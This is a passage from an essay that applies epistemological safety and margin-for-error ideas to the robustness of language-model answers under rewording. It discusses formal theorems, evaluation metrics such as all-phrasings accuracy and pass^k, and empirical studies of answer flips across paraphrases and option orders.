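Even when a model answers two wordings by the same method, an error on the second counts only if the case is close. According to 3:16 AM's *John Hawthorne Maps Out Williamsonian Safety Conditions in Epistemology*, the philosopher John Hawthorne points out that epistemologists who agree on the word "close" often disagree about its meaning. Some are thinking of danger, others of chance, similarity, normality, or what could easily have happened. There are at least four ways to measure closeness between prompts.

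On one measure, two prompts are close if a user could turn one into the other by inserting, deleting or replacing a few characters. This is easy to compute but has little to do with what the prompt asks. Adding two letters to "What is the capital of Austria?" turns it into "What is the capital of Australia?", which changes the correct answer from Vienna to Canberra. Translating the original question into Finnish changes nearly every character, but the correct answer is still Vienna.

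One standard for nearby cases is sameness of meaning, which most rewording experiments use. But it counts some very odd prompts as nearby, such as a question wrapped in seven subordinate clauses, which nobody would type.

Of the possible measures of closeness, the likelihood that the user would have typed the prompt comes nearest to the phrase "could easily have been false". We can't apply it to exact strings, because any particular string of twenty words is extremely improbable, including the one the user typed. We also can't count every string with some chance of being typed as close. Hawthorne makes the same point about physics, which assigns a tiny chance to all sorts of wild events. If each of them counted, we would know hardly anything about the future. A better measure is how small a change in the user, or the user's mood, would have produced the other wording.

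**Similarity of internal processing.** Two prompts are close if they produce similar values inside the model. This standard could explain why a misspelling that the model processes much like the correct spelling is a smaller change than it looks on the page. But two prompts that get different answers must produce different values somewhere inside the model, at the latest in the final step. If any such difference ruled out closeness, no change of prompt that changes the answer would count as a nearby case.

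| Change to the prompt | Edited characters | Meaning | What the user could easily have typed | Internal processing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typo ("Germny") | Close | Close | Close | Probably close |
| Answer options in another order | Fairly far | Close, though the correct letter may change | Close for anyone writing a quiz | Has to be measured |
| Irrelevant sentence added | Far | Same question | Depends on the sentence | Has to be measured |
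| Another language | Far | Close | Close for a bilingual user | Perhaps close for names |
| False hint added | Far | Same question, with false evidence added | Close if the user is misinformed | Has to be measured |

These standards can be used together because they bear on different premises. Two prompts ask the same question if they mean the same thing, and the model's internal processing helps determine whether it answers them by the same method. A changed prompt is a nearby case if the user could easily have typed it instead. The number of edited characters doesn't determine any of these things directly, though it's a fair guide to which typos are easy to make.

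A typo is the clearest case of a nearby change, so if a model stops answering "Berlin" when the question is missing one letter, that counts strongly against the safety of its answer. A failure when the options are reordered counts nearly as strongly, since whoever wrote the quiz usually had no reason to prefer one order. Whether adding an irrelevant sentence counts as a nearby change depends on the sentence. Many people add "I'm asking for my daughter's homework", but few add a remark about the sleeping habits of cats. Whether a translation counts depends on the user. If a model answers correctly in English and wrongly in Swahili, its answer to someone who speaks only English is no less safe. A false hint changes the evidence as well as the wording, so it is closer to the fake barns than to a paraphrase.

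A rewording can count as a nearby case even though the user has already typed the short wording by the time the model begins to answer. One could object that the danger has passed by then, as it had for the Halloween guest who decided against his disguise. But with greedy decoding the typed prompt fixes the answer, so if only that prompt counted, every correct answer would be safe, including guesses. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a case that shows why nearby cases can't be limited to those with the same history. Sally walks into a showroom and sees red shoes under red lights. If there could easily have been white shoes on the shelf, which would have looked just the same, she doesn't know that the shoes are red, even though somebody put them out before she arrived. A user's choice of wording is also less like the guest's considered decision than like McBride's version of the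 story, in which the guest tosses a coin, since hardly anyone deliberates over whether to type "the capital of" or "the city which is the capital of".

The closeness that matters for knowledge may also not be symmetric. If one city is close to another, the second is close to the first, but Hawthorne doubts that this holds for the cases relevant to knowledge. He considers replacing closeness with normality, which is not symmetric. An error on "Germny" then needn't count against a correct answer on "Germany", because the misspelt prompt is less normal, but an error on "Germany" would count against a correct answer on "Germny". That seems about right for bizarre prompts, though typos are so common that it's hard to call them abnormal.

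### From one question to another in small steps

Small changes add up, however one defines closeness. In *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, Hornischer (2026) formalises this observation as a theorem and explicitly compares robust behaviour in an AI model with safe belief in a person.

The theorem uses a symbol from modal logic, the logic of possibility and necessity. Let s be an input to the model, such as an image or a prompt, and let φ be a behaviour that an observer can see, such as answering Berlin. Then □φ, "box φ", means that the model shows φ robustly:

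□φ holds on s if and only if φ holds on every input relevantly similar to s.

A behaviour φ is robust for the model as a whole if φ → □φ holds on every input, meaning that whenever the model shows φ on one input, it also shows φ on all similar inputs. Hornischer does not define trustworthiness and assumes only that trustworthy behaviour must be robust.

**Theorem 1.** Suppose the inputs form a path-connected space, meaning that one can move continuously from any input to any other without leaving the space. Suppose also that two inputs count as similar when the distance between them is less than some fixed ε > 0. If trustworthy behaviour is always robust, then the model shows any given trustworthy behaviour either on every input or on none.

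The proof takes four steps:

1. Suppose that the model shows a trustworthy behaviour φ on input s but not on input s′.
2. Because the space is path-connected, there is a chain of inputs s₀, s₁, …, sₙ that starts at s and ends at s′, with each less than ε from the next.
3. The model shows φ on s₀. Since φ is trustworthy, the model shows it robustly there, and therefore shows it on s₁ too.
4. The same reasoning leads from s₁ to s₂ and so on to sₙ, which is s′. But the model does not show φ on s′, so the supposition was false.

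Prompts are strings of characters, and nobody can slide continuously from one to another. This doesn't matter, because the theorem also holds for any similarity relation, provided that a chain of similar inputs links every input to every other. Here is such a chain for Germany:

1. What is the capital of Germany?
2. Which city is Germany's capital?
3. Which city is the seat of Germany's government?
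4. Which city has been the seat of Germany's government since the war?
5. Which city was the seat of Germany's government after the war?
6. Which city was the seat of West Germany's government?

Most people would accept each prompt as a rough paraphrase of the one before it. The answer to the first three is Berlin, and the answer to the last is Bonn. The fourth and fifth have no single correct answer, because West Germany's government was in Bonn for decades and East Germany's was in East Berlin. If rough paraphrases count as similar prompts, a model that robustly answers Berlin must give that answer to all six. A model that knows German history will therefore fail the robustness test at some point in the list.

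We could count only exact synonyms as similar. Since a synonym of a synonym is a synonym, no chain would lead from one question to another. The prompts would fall into separate clusters, one for each question, and the theorem would require only that the model treat each cluster uniformly, as it should. But ordinary language has few exact synonyms, and any choice of where in the list the question changed looks arbitrary.

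Alternatively, we could test whether the model answers correctly rather than whether it answers Berlin. Method-wide safety is about truth, so a version of it that covers neighbouring questions would let the model switch to Bonn when the correct answer changes to Bonn. But the theorem applies to correct answering as well. If every prompt next to a correctly answered one were also answered correctly, then one correct answer would guarantee correct answers to all the prompts connected to it by a chain. So a model that answers some of these connected prompts correctly and others incorrectly must answer at least one prompt correctly while getting a neighbouring prompt wrong.

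### Margins for error

This does not undermine the safety condition, which requires known answers to be safe but does not require every correct answer to be safe. Williamson's work on margins for error shows why the difference matters.

In one of his examples, a person looks at a tree and correctly believes that it is 600 inches tall. The person doesn't know this, because nobody can tell 600 inches from 601 by sight, and they could easily have held the same belief about a tree an inch taller. To know something about the height by looking, the person needs a belief that would still be true if the tree were slightly taller or shorter, such as that it is over 300 inches tall. A true belief is not knowledge if a slight change in the facts would make it false.

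Hornischer notes that the proof of Theorem 1 resembles another of Williamson's arguments. A person feels cold at dawn and warms up so gradually that by noon they feel hot. Suppose that whenever they feel cold, they are in a position to know it. This knowledge must be reliable, so they must also feel cold a millisecond later, when their condition is almost the same. Repeating this reasoning for each millisecond leads to the conclusion that they feel cold at noon, which contradicts the fact that they feel hot then. Williamson concludes that people can feel cold without being in a position to know it.

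A defender of safety can treat the list of prompts in the same way. If the model knows the answer to prompt 2, safety implies that it answers prompt 3 correctly, but not that it knows the answer to prompt 3. Without that knowledge, nothing follows about prompt 4. The inference from one prompt to the next stops at an answer that is correct but too close to an error to be knowledge. The theorem rules out the stronger idea that a model's correct answers could all have a margin around them while it still makes mistakes somewhere on the list.

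### Three notions of robustness

Theorem 1 depends on a chain that links all the inputs. The main result in Hornischer instead assumes four principles about robust and trustworthy behaviour. In these principles, T is the set of trustworthy behaviours, ◇φ (¬□¬φ) means that the model shows φ on at least one similar input, and E means "on some input, near or far".

- **Factivity:** □φ → φ. If the model shows a behaviour robustly, it shows it.
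- **Robustness:** for every φ in T, φ → □φ. Trustworthy behaviour is robust.
- **Countermodels:** for every φ in T, ¬φ → E□¬φ. If there is an input on which the model doesn't show a trustworthy behaviour, there is one on which it robustly doesn't. A question about the boiling point of water, for example, should be nowhere near getting the answer Berlin.
- **Moore-closure:** if φ is in T, so is φ ∨ □¬φ, or something logically equivalent to it. This formula means that no small change can trick the model into φ if it isn't already showing it. If we trust the behaviour, we should also be able to trust that nobody can easily trick the model into it.

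Theorem 2 states that the four together imply ◇φ ↔ □φ for every trustworthy φ. If even one similar prompt gets the answer Berlin, all similar prompts do, so there are no borderline prompts.

To see why, suppose there is a borderline prompt, which doesn't get the answer Berlin although a similar prompt does. On that prompt, "the model answers Berlin, or robustly doesn't" is false. By Moore-closure this description is itself a trustworthy behaviour, so by Countermodels there is some prompt on which it is robustly false. On that prompt the model robustly doesn't answer Berlin, and yet, by Factivity, some similar prompt gets the answer Berlin. These contradict each other. So a prompt gets the answer Berlin whenever a similar one does, and by Robustness all the prompts similar to it then get Berlin as well. (The proof adapts a result that the logician Frederic Fitch published in 1963, about whether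 every truth can be known.)

Which principle to give up depends on what robustness means. Theorem 1 used *uniform* robustness, which sets one fixed range ε for all inputs. If trustworthy means robust, uniform robustness satisfies all four principles but leads to triviality. It works well when the inputs fall into well-separated groups, but in many tasks, some inputs that need different answers are within any useful range of each other.

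The *non-uniform* notion requires only that each input have its own range, however small, within which the behaviour stays the same. It keeps Factivity, Robustness and Moore-closure and gives up Countermodels. The chain argument no longer works, because the ranges can shrink as the inputs approach the point where the answer changes. But the notion is too easy to satisfy. Hornischer considers a network that answers "stop sign" whenever it gives that label a probability above 0.9. Because such networks normally compute continuous functions, a small enough change to the image will leave the probability above 0.9, so the network counts as robust however badly its makers trained it. The problem is worse for text. If we measure distance in edited characters and choose a range of less than one edit, the only prompt within range is the original, so every answer counts as robust.

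The *probabilistic* notion gives each input a set of weights over inputs, with more weight on those most similar to it. A behaviour is robust on an input if the inputs that produce it have more than some threshold τ of the total weight. Suppose that a model answers Berlin to the first three prompts in the list about Germany and Bonn to the rest. Suppose also that the weights for prompt 3 are a half on prompt 3 itself and a quarter on each of prompts 2 and 4. The prompts that get Berlin then have 0.75 of the weight, so the answer to prompt 3 is robust with a threshold of 0.7, even though the chain stops because prompt 4 gets Bonn, but it is not robust with a threshold of 0.8.

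Factivity fails for this notion, since a behaviour can dominate among an input's neighbours but not occur on the input itself. A weaker form of Factivity holds under plausible conditions, and together with the other three principles it still rules out borderline cases (inputs where the behaviour's weight lies between 1 − τ and τ). Allowing borderline cases therefore requires giving up Countermodels here as well.

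Hornischer thinks the probabilistic notion is the most promising of the three, but unfinished. The notion departs from safety as Sosa and Williamson understand it, because it tolerates some errors in nearby cases. Even Pritchard, who tolerates a few, would not accept an error on a prompt as close as prompt 4 is to prompt 3. Closure can also fail with any threshold below 1. If a model answers Berlin for Germany and Vienna for Austria across 80 per cent of the weight each, with independent errors, it gets both right across only 64 per cent, so a threshold of 0.7 makes each answer robust but not the pair.

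## Measures that separate stable from fragile correct answers

Testing a model on the chosen nearby prompts produces a grid of right and wrong answers, with a row for each question and a column for each wording. Researchers usually summarize the grid by its average. An example with two hypothetical models shows what the average leaves out.

Suppose two models each answer ten questions, with each question put in ten wordings. Model A answers eight questions correctly in every wording and the other two incorrectly in every wording. Model B answers every question correctly in eight wordings and incorrectly in the other two. Both models answer 80 of the 100 prompts correctly, but all of B's correct answers are fragile, whereas rewording never changes whether A is right. If all ten wordings of a question are nearby cases and B uses the same method for all of them, none of B's answers has method-wide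 safety.

### Averages and worst cases

Let cᵢⱼ be 1 if the model answers question i correctly in wording j, and 0 if it doesn't. With N questions and m wordings:

- average accuracy = (1/Nm) Σᵢ Σⱼ cᵢⱼ
- accuracy in wording j: aⱼ = (1/N) Σᵢ cᵢⱼ
- worst-wording accuracy = minⱼ aⱼ
- spread between the best and worst wording = maxⱼ aⱼ − minⱼ aⱼ
- all-phrasings accuracy = (1/N) Σᵢ minⱼ cᵢⱼ

In the last formula, a question counts only if the model answers it correctly in every wording. All-phrasings accuracy is therefore 80% for A and 0% for B.

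Worst-wording accuracy may not separate the two models. If B always fails on the same two wordings, its worst-wording accuracy is 0% and its spread is 100 points. But if B makes two errors on each wording, it scores 80% on every wording and its spread is zero, the same as A's.

Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, score models by column in this way. They reword the instructions for a whole task, such as finding a rhyme, and test each version on many examples. They recommend the maximum score across wordings for developers building one fixed instruction into a product, and the average for anyone assessing robustness. Their combined score is the maximum multiplied by 1 − (maximum − average). Models A and B both get a combined score of 0.8, whether B's errors are spread evenly across wordings (0.8 × 1) or confined to two of them (1 × 0.8).

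When a researcher rewords each question separately, the third wording of one question is unrelated to the third wording of another, so columns mean little. *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (Cao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) instead takes the lowest score across eleven wordings of each question and averages these scores over all the questions. The paper grades answers on a continuous scale, but with right-or-wrong marking its measure is the same as all-phrasings accuracy.

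Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, compare all-phrasings accuracy with the share of questions that a model answers correctly in at least one wording. They call the difference the reliability gap. It is zero for A and 100 points for B. They take the higher figure as an approximate upper limit on what the model knows, which is generous, since a model can also get one wording right by chance. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a model that guessed afresh each time would get at least one of ten wordings right for 94% of the questions. (Their own questions are open-ended, so guessing helps much less.)

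Some measures of instability also fail to detect B's fragility. Faghih and colleagues report how often a model answers the original question correctly but gets most of the wordings in the set wrong. B never does this, because it is right on eight wordings out of ten. Taking a majority vote would raise its accuracy to 100%. Their simpler measure, the share of questions on which a model's answers disagree at all, is 100% for B and zero for A.

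### The chance of being right k times in a row

All-phrasings accuracy depends heavily on how many wordings the researcher tries. A model with an independent 2% chance of failing on each wording will answer 82% of questions correctly in every wording when there are ten, but only 13% when there are a hundred. Adding wordings can lower the score but never raise it, so scores from tests with different numbers of wordings aren't comparable.

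One remedy is to fix a number k and estimate the probability that k draws will all be correct. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced this measure, pass^k, for AI agents, models that carry out tasks by using software tools. (It is easy to confuse with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds.) If a model succeeds in c of n trials on a question, the estimate for that question is

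C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The score for the whole test is the average over questions.

If we treat the ten wordings as B's trials, then c = 8 and n = 10, so for k = 2 the estimate is C(8, 2)/C(10, 2) = 28/45, or about 62%. This equals 8/10 × 7/9, the chance that two different trials picked at random are both correct. Model A still gets 80%. The estimate equals average accuracy at k = 1 and all-phrasings accuracy at k = 10.

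Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, explain that squaring the success rate overestimates on average, because it can count the same successful trial twice. For B, squaring gives 64%. The difference between the two methods grows with k. For k = 5, raising B's success rate to the fifth power gives 33%, while the method that never counts a trial twice gives 22%.

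Yao and colleagues repeat the same task rather than rewording it by hand. A second language model plays the customer, and its words differ from run to run, so the trials vary both the customer's wording and the agent's random choices. GPT-4o completed about 61% of their retail tasks on a single attempt. If every task had been equally hard for it, it would have succeeded eight times in a row only about 2% of the time. They estimated the actual rate at roughly 25%, so GPT-4o's failures must have been concentrated on some tasks, as A's are, though less completely.

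The formula assumes the trials are independent. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) shows that if the trials share a hidden condition, the chance of k successes is at least as high as independence would imply, and usually higher. Suppose a service works perfectly on four days out of five and fails completely on the fifth. Two trials will both succeed 80% of the time if they are run on the same day, but only 64% of the time if they are run on unrelated days. A researcher who runs every trial in one afternoon may therefore overestimate how dependable the service is over a month.

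### Agreement without a known answer

To compute any of these scores, a researcher has to know the correct answers. When nobody does, it is still possible to measure how far a model agrees with itself. One measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which economists use for the concentration of markets. If sₐ is the share of the model's responses that give answer a, the index is

H = Σₐ sₐ²

One measure of stability is the chance that two responses picked at random match, if the same response can be picked twice. A model that answers Berlin to eight wordings of a question and Hamburg to two scores 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68.

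In *Measuring LLM Self-consistency*, Jacomy and Borra (2024) applied the index to several models by asking when each of 128 people was born, using 32 wordings and as little randomness as each model's settings allowed. They argue that perfect agreement is enough to reasonably rule out epistemic luck. GPT-4 gave 24 February 1955 as Steve Jobs's birth date for all 32 wordings so, on their account, it knows when he was born.

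This claim is too strong, because a model that wrongly answered Hamburg to every wording of the question would also score a perfect 1. Jacomy and Borra's own results include such consistent errors. Falcon-7B gave perfectly consistent dates for 20 people but was right about only one of them. Even GPT-4 was wrong about nearly one in ten of the people for whom its answers were perfectly consistent.

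An answer can be true and stay the same across rewordings, yet still be correct by luck. Suppose a student tosses a coin to choose between two dates for Jobs's birth, memorises the winner, and gives it to everyone who asks, however they phrase the question. If the coin picked the right date, the student's answers are all true and consistent, but only by luck. A model could similarly learn the right date from a single web page whose author had guessed. Rewording the question shows whether the answer depends on luck in the wording, but not whether it depends on luck in the training text. Jacomy and Borra accept that better procedures would narrow the cases in which a model can be said to know.

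### What a clean record proves

Suppose that a model's answer survives 32 rewordings without a flip. Let f be the chance that a randomly chosen rewording would flip it. If the trials are independent, the chance of a clean record is (1 − f)³². To find the highest flip rate compatible with that record at 95% confidence, set this chance equal to 5%:

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/32) ≈ 0.09

So the true flip rate could still be about 9%. Lowering this upper limit to 1% would take 299 trials without a flip, and no finite number would lower it to zero. Milletarì and Kundu similarly point out that when every trial succeeds, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, but that doesn't mean the model will always succeed.

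Even the 9% limit assumes that the researcher drew the wordings independently from the prompts that users might type. Nobody who writes paraphrases by hand does this, and neither did Jacomy and Borra, who made their 32 wordings by combining five small edits, such as replacing "date" with "day" or leaving off the first capital letter. If only one of those edits, say the word order, makes any difference to a model, the 32 prompts amount to two prompts tried sixteen times each. A researcher also can't simply look for the wordings most likely to cause trouble, because Cao and colleagues found that different models rarely had the same worst prompt, and that neither a prompt's perplexity (how low a probability the model assigns to its text) nor the model's internal states predicted performance well.

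Repeated trials also can't make up for a small number of questions. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 attempts at each. Treating these as 400 independent observations gave a standard error of 2.5 percentage points for the average. The correct figure was 7.3 points, because more attempts at the same tasks add little information about how the agent would do on others.

Bad paraphrases cause the opposite error, making a model look more fragile than it is. Faghih and colleagues had one model write the paraphrases, then used two automatic checks to remove any that changed the meaning. Human annotators agreed with the results for 92–98% of the pairs they examined, but all-phrasings accuracy is very sensitive to the bad paraphrases that remain. If 5% of paraphrases change the question, and the errors are independent, about 40% of questions with ten paraphrases will have at least one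 bad one. Faghih and colleagues say that stricter checks left their conclusions unchanged. Mizrahi and colleagues found that bad paraphrases hardly affected how models ranked on average and maximum scores, but a few bad paraphrases affect those scores much less than they affect all-phrasings accuracy.

Even with perfect paraphrases, a clean record can't show that an answer is safe in Sosa's or Williamson's sense.

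### From scores to conditions

The table gives each measure's score for the two models and the condition on knowledge that the measure comes closest to testing. The models' wrong answers to a question are all assumed to be the same.

| Measure | Model A | Model B | Closest condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 80% | 80% | Adherence as a matter of degree, as in Roush's account |
| Worst-wording accuracy | 80% | 0% to 80% | None, since it rates a wording across many questions |
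| All-phrasings accuracy | 80% | 0% | Adherence and method-wide safety together |
| pass^k, for k = 2 | 80% | 62% | Adherence over two draws |
| Herfindahl-Hirschman index | 1 | 0.68 | None, since the answers may all be false |

All-phrasings accuracy is a stricter standard than method-wide safety. If B said "I don't know" wherever it now gives a wrong answer, it would never give a false answer, but its score would still be 0%. A better test of method-wide safety would count the questions that a model answers correctly in at least one wording and falsely in none. By that count, the more cautious B would score 100%. Faghih and colleagues record refusals separately from errors on their factual questions, so a researcher could calculate this figure from data like theirs.

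None of the measures tests sensitivity, and all of them give every wording equal weight, however unlikely a user would be to type it.

### Measures in use in 2025 and 2026

Evaluators of agents still rely mainly on the average. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) criticizes many papers for reporting only the success rate on one attempt, too often from a single run. Evaluators who report more than the average mostly use pass^k. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) introduces Thinkingbox, a benchmark of business tasks with 20 trials for each task. It estimates pass^k by raising the success rate to the power k. This estimate is biased, but the paper uses it because the unbiased estimate is zero whenever an agent succeeds fewer than k times.

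Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, use twelve measures, including one for repeated runs and one for paraphrases. For repeated runs, they average (2p − 1)² over tasks, where p is the agent's success rate on a task. If we again treat the ten wordings as runs, A scores 1 and B scores 0.36. An agent that failed every time would also score 1. For paraphrases, they divide accuracy on the reworded tasks by accuracy on the originals and cap the result at 1. If B's errors are spread evenly across wordings, B scores 1 on this measure.

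In question answering, researchers more often reword the question and turn randomness off. Faghih and colleagues do this for 13 models, as does *Hallucination-R1* (2026), which counts an error only if the paraphrase means the same as the original. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) used five paraphrases of nearly every question in a set of about 54,000, though Faghih and colleagues criticise it for relying mainly on overall accuracy. Reliable@k, from *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025), is the measure most similar to all-phrasings accuracy. It gives credit only if a model passes all k prompts in a closely related group.

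*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) treats consistency across repeated runs and consistency across paraphrases as separate properties. Most of these evaluations measure only one of them, but an ordinary user faces both kinds of variation at once, because the user might have phrased the question differently and the model might have sampled different words.

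## What rewording and reordering do to model answers

Jacomy and Borra's test on birth dates connects rewording most directly to epistemic luck. Its figures come from 2023, and later experiments on newer models gave different results, though not entirely reassuring ones.

### Birth dates and luck

Jacomy and Borra asked each model to complete 32 versions of the sentence "Using the YYYY-MM-DD format, the precise date {name} was born is" for each of 128 people. They chose the people from Wikipedia's lists for Portland (Oregon), France, Japan and Ethiopia, with as many women as men and a wide range of fame. They tested seven models, one of them both with and without modified prompts and another on two dates, and collected 36,864 answers. They kept the temperature, which controls randomness in word choice, at or near zero.

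The July 2023 version of GPT-4 gave the right date in 54.4% of its answers. When all 32 of its answers about a person agreed, they were right 90.8% of the time. In weaker models, such as Falcon-7B, agreement was a much less reliable sign that the answer was right. FLAN-T5 was never right about anyone, but its answers still agreed completely for four people.

Models were much more consistent about famous people. Across the 128 people, the correlation between consistency, averaged over all the models, and views of the person's Wikipedia page was 0.72. GPT-4's consistency index reached 80% at about 100,000 page views, while an older GPT-3 model's reached it at about a million. Jacomy and Borra's explanation is that a model recalls a date better if the date appeared often in its training data. Fame probably also accounts for much of the rise from 54.4% to 90.8%, since a famous person's birth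 date is easier to get right and to repeat.

When GPT-4's dates for a person disagreed, they usually didn't disagree by much. Their standard deviation averaged 296 days, against about 46 years for one version of Llama 2. This recalls Williamson's tree, whose height an observer can know only roughly. GPT-4 may have been in a similar position with minor celebrities, reliably right about the decade but not about the day. In a separate demonstration for classrooms, Jacomy and Borra asked ChatGPT about the singer Jon Micah Sumrall, who according to Wikipedia was born on 13 October 1980. It gave dates in 1977, 1978, 1979 and 1980. (They asked the same question again and again in an ordinary chat window, so these differences came from random draws and not from the wording.)

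To apply the philosophers' definition, they count whatever a model asserts as its belief, and treat consistency as an external justification, which need not be available to the model. They conclude that language models can know some things, but that if a model's answers vary, its correct ones are right by luck. This standard is about as strict as Sosa's, and stricter in one respect, because a model that gave the right date 31 times and no date once would also not count as knowing it. They add that models do not detect their own inconsistency. When they asked ChatGPT whether it knew Sumrall's birth date with certainty, it sometimes said yes and gave a wrong date, and sometimes said no.

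### Older results and faulty scoring

Fierro and colleagues point out that the usual protocol for measuring what a model knows credits it with a fact if it answers correctly under a single wording. Earlier work had already given reason to doubt this practice: Elazar and colleagues, cited by Faghih and colleagues, showed in 2021 that models often answered reworded factual questions inconsistently. Sclar and colleagues then found that trivial changes of format could change a model's accuracy by as much as 76 percentage points. GSM-Symbolic, a set of altered school mathematics problems, also produced large swings, but some of its alterations go beyond wording. Changing a number in a problem usually changes the correct answer, so a model that fails the new version has failed a different, neighbouring question.

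Some of the swings in score came from the marking. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave seven models the same questions in 12 templates, which differed in their instructions and in details such as whether letters or numbers labelled the options. A common way to mark multiple-choice tests is to ignore what the model writes and count the option to which it assigns the highest probability as its answer. With this method, the small model Gemma-2 scored between 25% and 90% on a set of school science questions, depending on the template. When another language model instead read the written answers and judged whether they were correct, the standard deviation across templates fell from 28 percentage points to about half a point. Hua and colleagues conclude that much of the reported fragility is an artefact of rigid marking.

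That seems right about averages, but in their own data, changing the template often changed whether the model got a particular question right. Human annotators marked the answers to 50 questions from each of six tests. On 73% of the questions, the 12 templates produced either all correct answers or all incorrect ones, which Hua and colleagues take as a sign that templates matter little. On the other 27%, the model was right with some templates and wrong with others. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, that share was 48%.

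The 73% also includes questions that a model got wrong every time. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, GPT-4.1-mini was either always right or always wrong on 88% of the questions. The same model answered only about 16% of SimpleQA questions correctly in Faghih and colleagues' tests, so it must have gotten most of that 88% wrong every time.

### Whether flips have become rarer

Faghih and colleagues reworded the questions themselves, not just the instructions around them, and marked each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, which came out in April 2025, the share of questions on which a model's marks varied fell from 40% to 30% on SimpleQA and from 28% to 8% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. Some of the variation on SimpleQA is between a correct answer and no answer, which breaches adherence but not method-wide safety.

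Average accuracy hides nearly all of this variation. Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, scored 16.9% on the original wording of TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and also 16.9% when scored by its most frequent result across wordings. The two results differed on 23% of the questions, but the gains and losses cancelled out.

A low rate of variation doesn't always mean that a model performs well. Llama-3.1 8B varied on only 4% of the SimpleQA questions because it declined to answer about 95% of the time. On mathematics, better models were generally more consistent. Within the Qwen3 family, larger models were more consistent than smaller ones, and writing out a long chain of reasoning before the answer also helped, though neither eliminated the variation.

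Faghih and colleagues suspect that a model that answers one wording of a question correctly has the information but often fails to retrieve it. To test this, they had models write several paraphrases of a SimpleQA question before answering it. Six of the seven models got more questions right, but most of them also got more wrong. GPT-3.5's correct answers rose from 9% to 12%, while its incorrect ones rose from 40% to 68%, because it declined to answer far less often. GPT-4.1 gained about two points in correct answers with hardly any more errors. For most of these models, the paraphrases seem to have encouraged guessing more than they helped with recall.

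The most encouraging results come from reasoning models, which are trained to write out their reasoning before they answer. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) tested eight of them on 1,037 questions from the Law School Admission Test, each with five answer options. The table shows the results for five of the models when Ku shuffled the options.

| Model | Correct, original order | Correct, shuffled | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Questions affected |
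|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 98.7% | 3 | 2 | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 97.9% | 98.0% | 5 | 6 | 1.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.7% | 97.4% | 14 | 11 | 2.4% |
| QwQ-32B | 93.2% | 93.2% | 32 | 32 | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B | 56.7% | 57.5% | 150 | 158 | 29.7% |

Changing the instructions made no significant difference to any model's accuracy on these questions. Ku tried a bare question, an elaborate prompt that cast the model as an expert tutor, and an instruction to reply with a single letter.

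A model that is nearly always right can change its answer on only a few questions. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) makes this point about tests that rotate the options so that each appears once in every position. If the model's choice on a question changes across the K orderings of K options, at least one of its K answers must be wrong. So the share of questions on which its choice changes can't exceed K(1 − A), where A is its average accuracy across the orderings. With five options and 99% accuracy, the limit is 5%.

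Ku compared only two orders, so the number of questions whose results changed can't be greater than the total number of errors in both. GPT-5 made about 25 errors in total, and its results changed on five questions. QwQ-32B made about 140, and its results changed on 64. GPT-5 was therefore steadier than its high accuracy alone guaranteed.

Even those five changes may not have been caused by the order of the options. When Ku asked GPT-5 each question five times without changing anything, on 18 questions its first answer was wrong but its most frequent answer was right. Random sampling therefore changed more results than shuffling did. Ku attributes the small models' changes to randomness because the gains and losses were nearly equal, but they would also be nearly equal if a new order helped on some questions and hurt on about as many others.

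Option order does affect small models' answers, and not only because the models favour certain positions or letters. *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) used questions with 20 options, most of which a model gave almost no probability when it judged them one at a time. The order of these improbable options should be irrelevant to the answer, but shuffling them alone, while the other options kept their places and letters, changed 15.3% of Qwen3-8B's answers and 6.0% of Gemma 4 12B's. Shuffling all the options changed 17.8% and 11.0%.

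On some kinds of problem, stronger models still change their answers when the prompt changes. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) used logic puzzles about relations such as "in front of" and "behind". Reordering the premises changed the accuracy of the GPT models by at most 1.4 points. Rewriting the premises fully, for instance by turning "A is in front of B" into "B is behind A", lowered GPT-5's accuracy by a further 11.2 points. Adding irrelevant premises changed GPT-5-mini's answers from right to wrong on 14.8% of the problems and from wrong to right on 14.6%, so its overall accuracy barely changed.

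Agents have improved only modestly. Rabanser and colleagues reworded the tasks of 15 models released between early 2024 and May 2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Most agents still performed well when the researchers made their tools fail or changed the format of their data, but many did worse when the researchers rephrased the instructions. The review *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) holds that prompt fragility has changed form. GPT-3's performance depended on the choice and order of the worked examples in its prompt, while that of later models may depend more on the requested output format, the structure of the conversation or the available tools.

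These results suggest that flips have become rare on clear multiple-choice questions that strong reasoning models answer almost perfectly. Flips remain common on obscure facts and in small models, and still occur in some puzzles and in tasks for agents. The evidence on obscure facts is the most dated, since the newest models in Faghih and colleagues' tests, GPT-4.1 and the Qwen3 family, came out in April 2025. We can also learn little from these experiments about chatbots that look things up. In 2024, Jacomy and Borra found that Google's Gemini did better on their hardest names, sometimes noting that sources disagreed about a date or that several people shared a name. They attributed this to Gemini being a larger system that contains a language model.

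The case against the model's knowing that Berlin is the capital of Germany depends a good deal on which answers flip. Jacomy and Borra's results on fame suggest that a model will change its answer about a minor musician's birthday much more readily than its answer about a European capital. A high flip rate on obscure questions supports the claim that the model doesn't know those answers, but it is weak evidence that the model doesn't know the capital of Germany.

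### When the paraphrase changes the question

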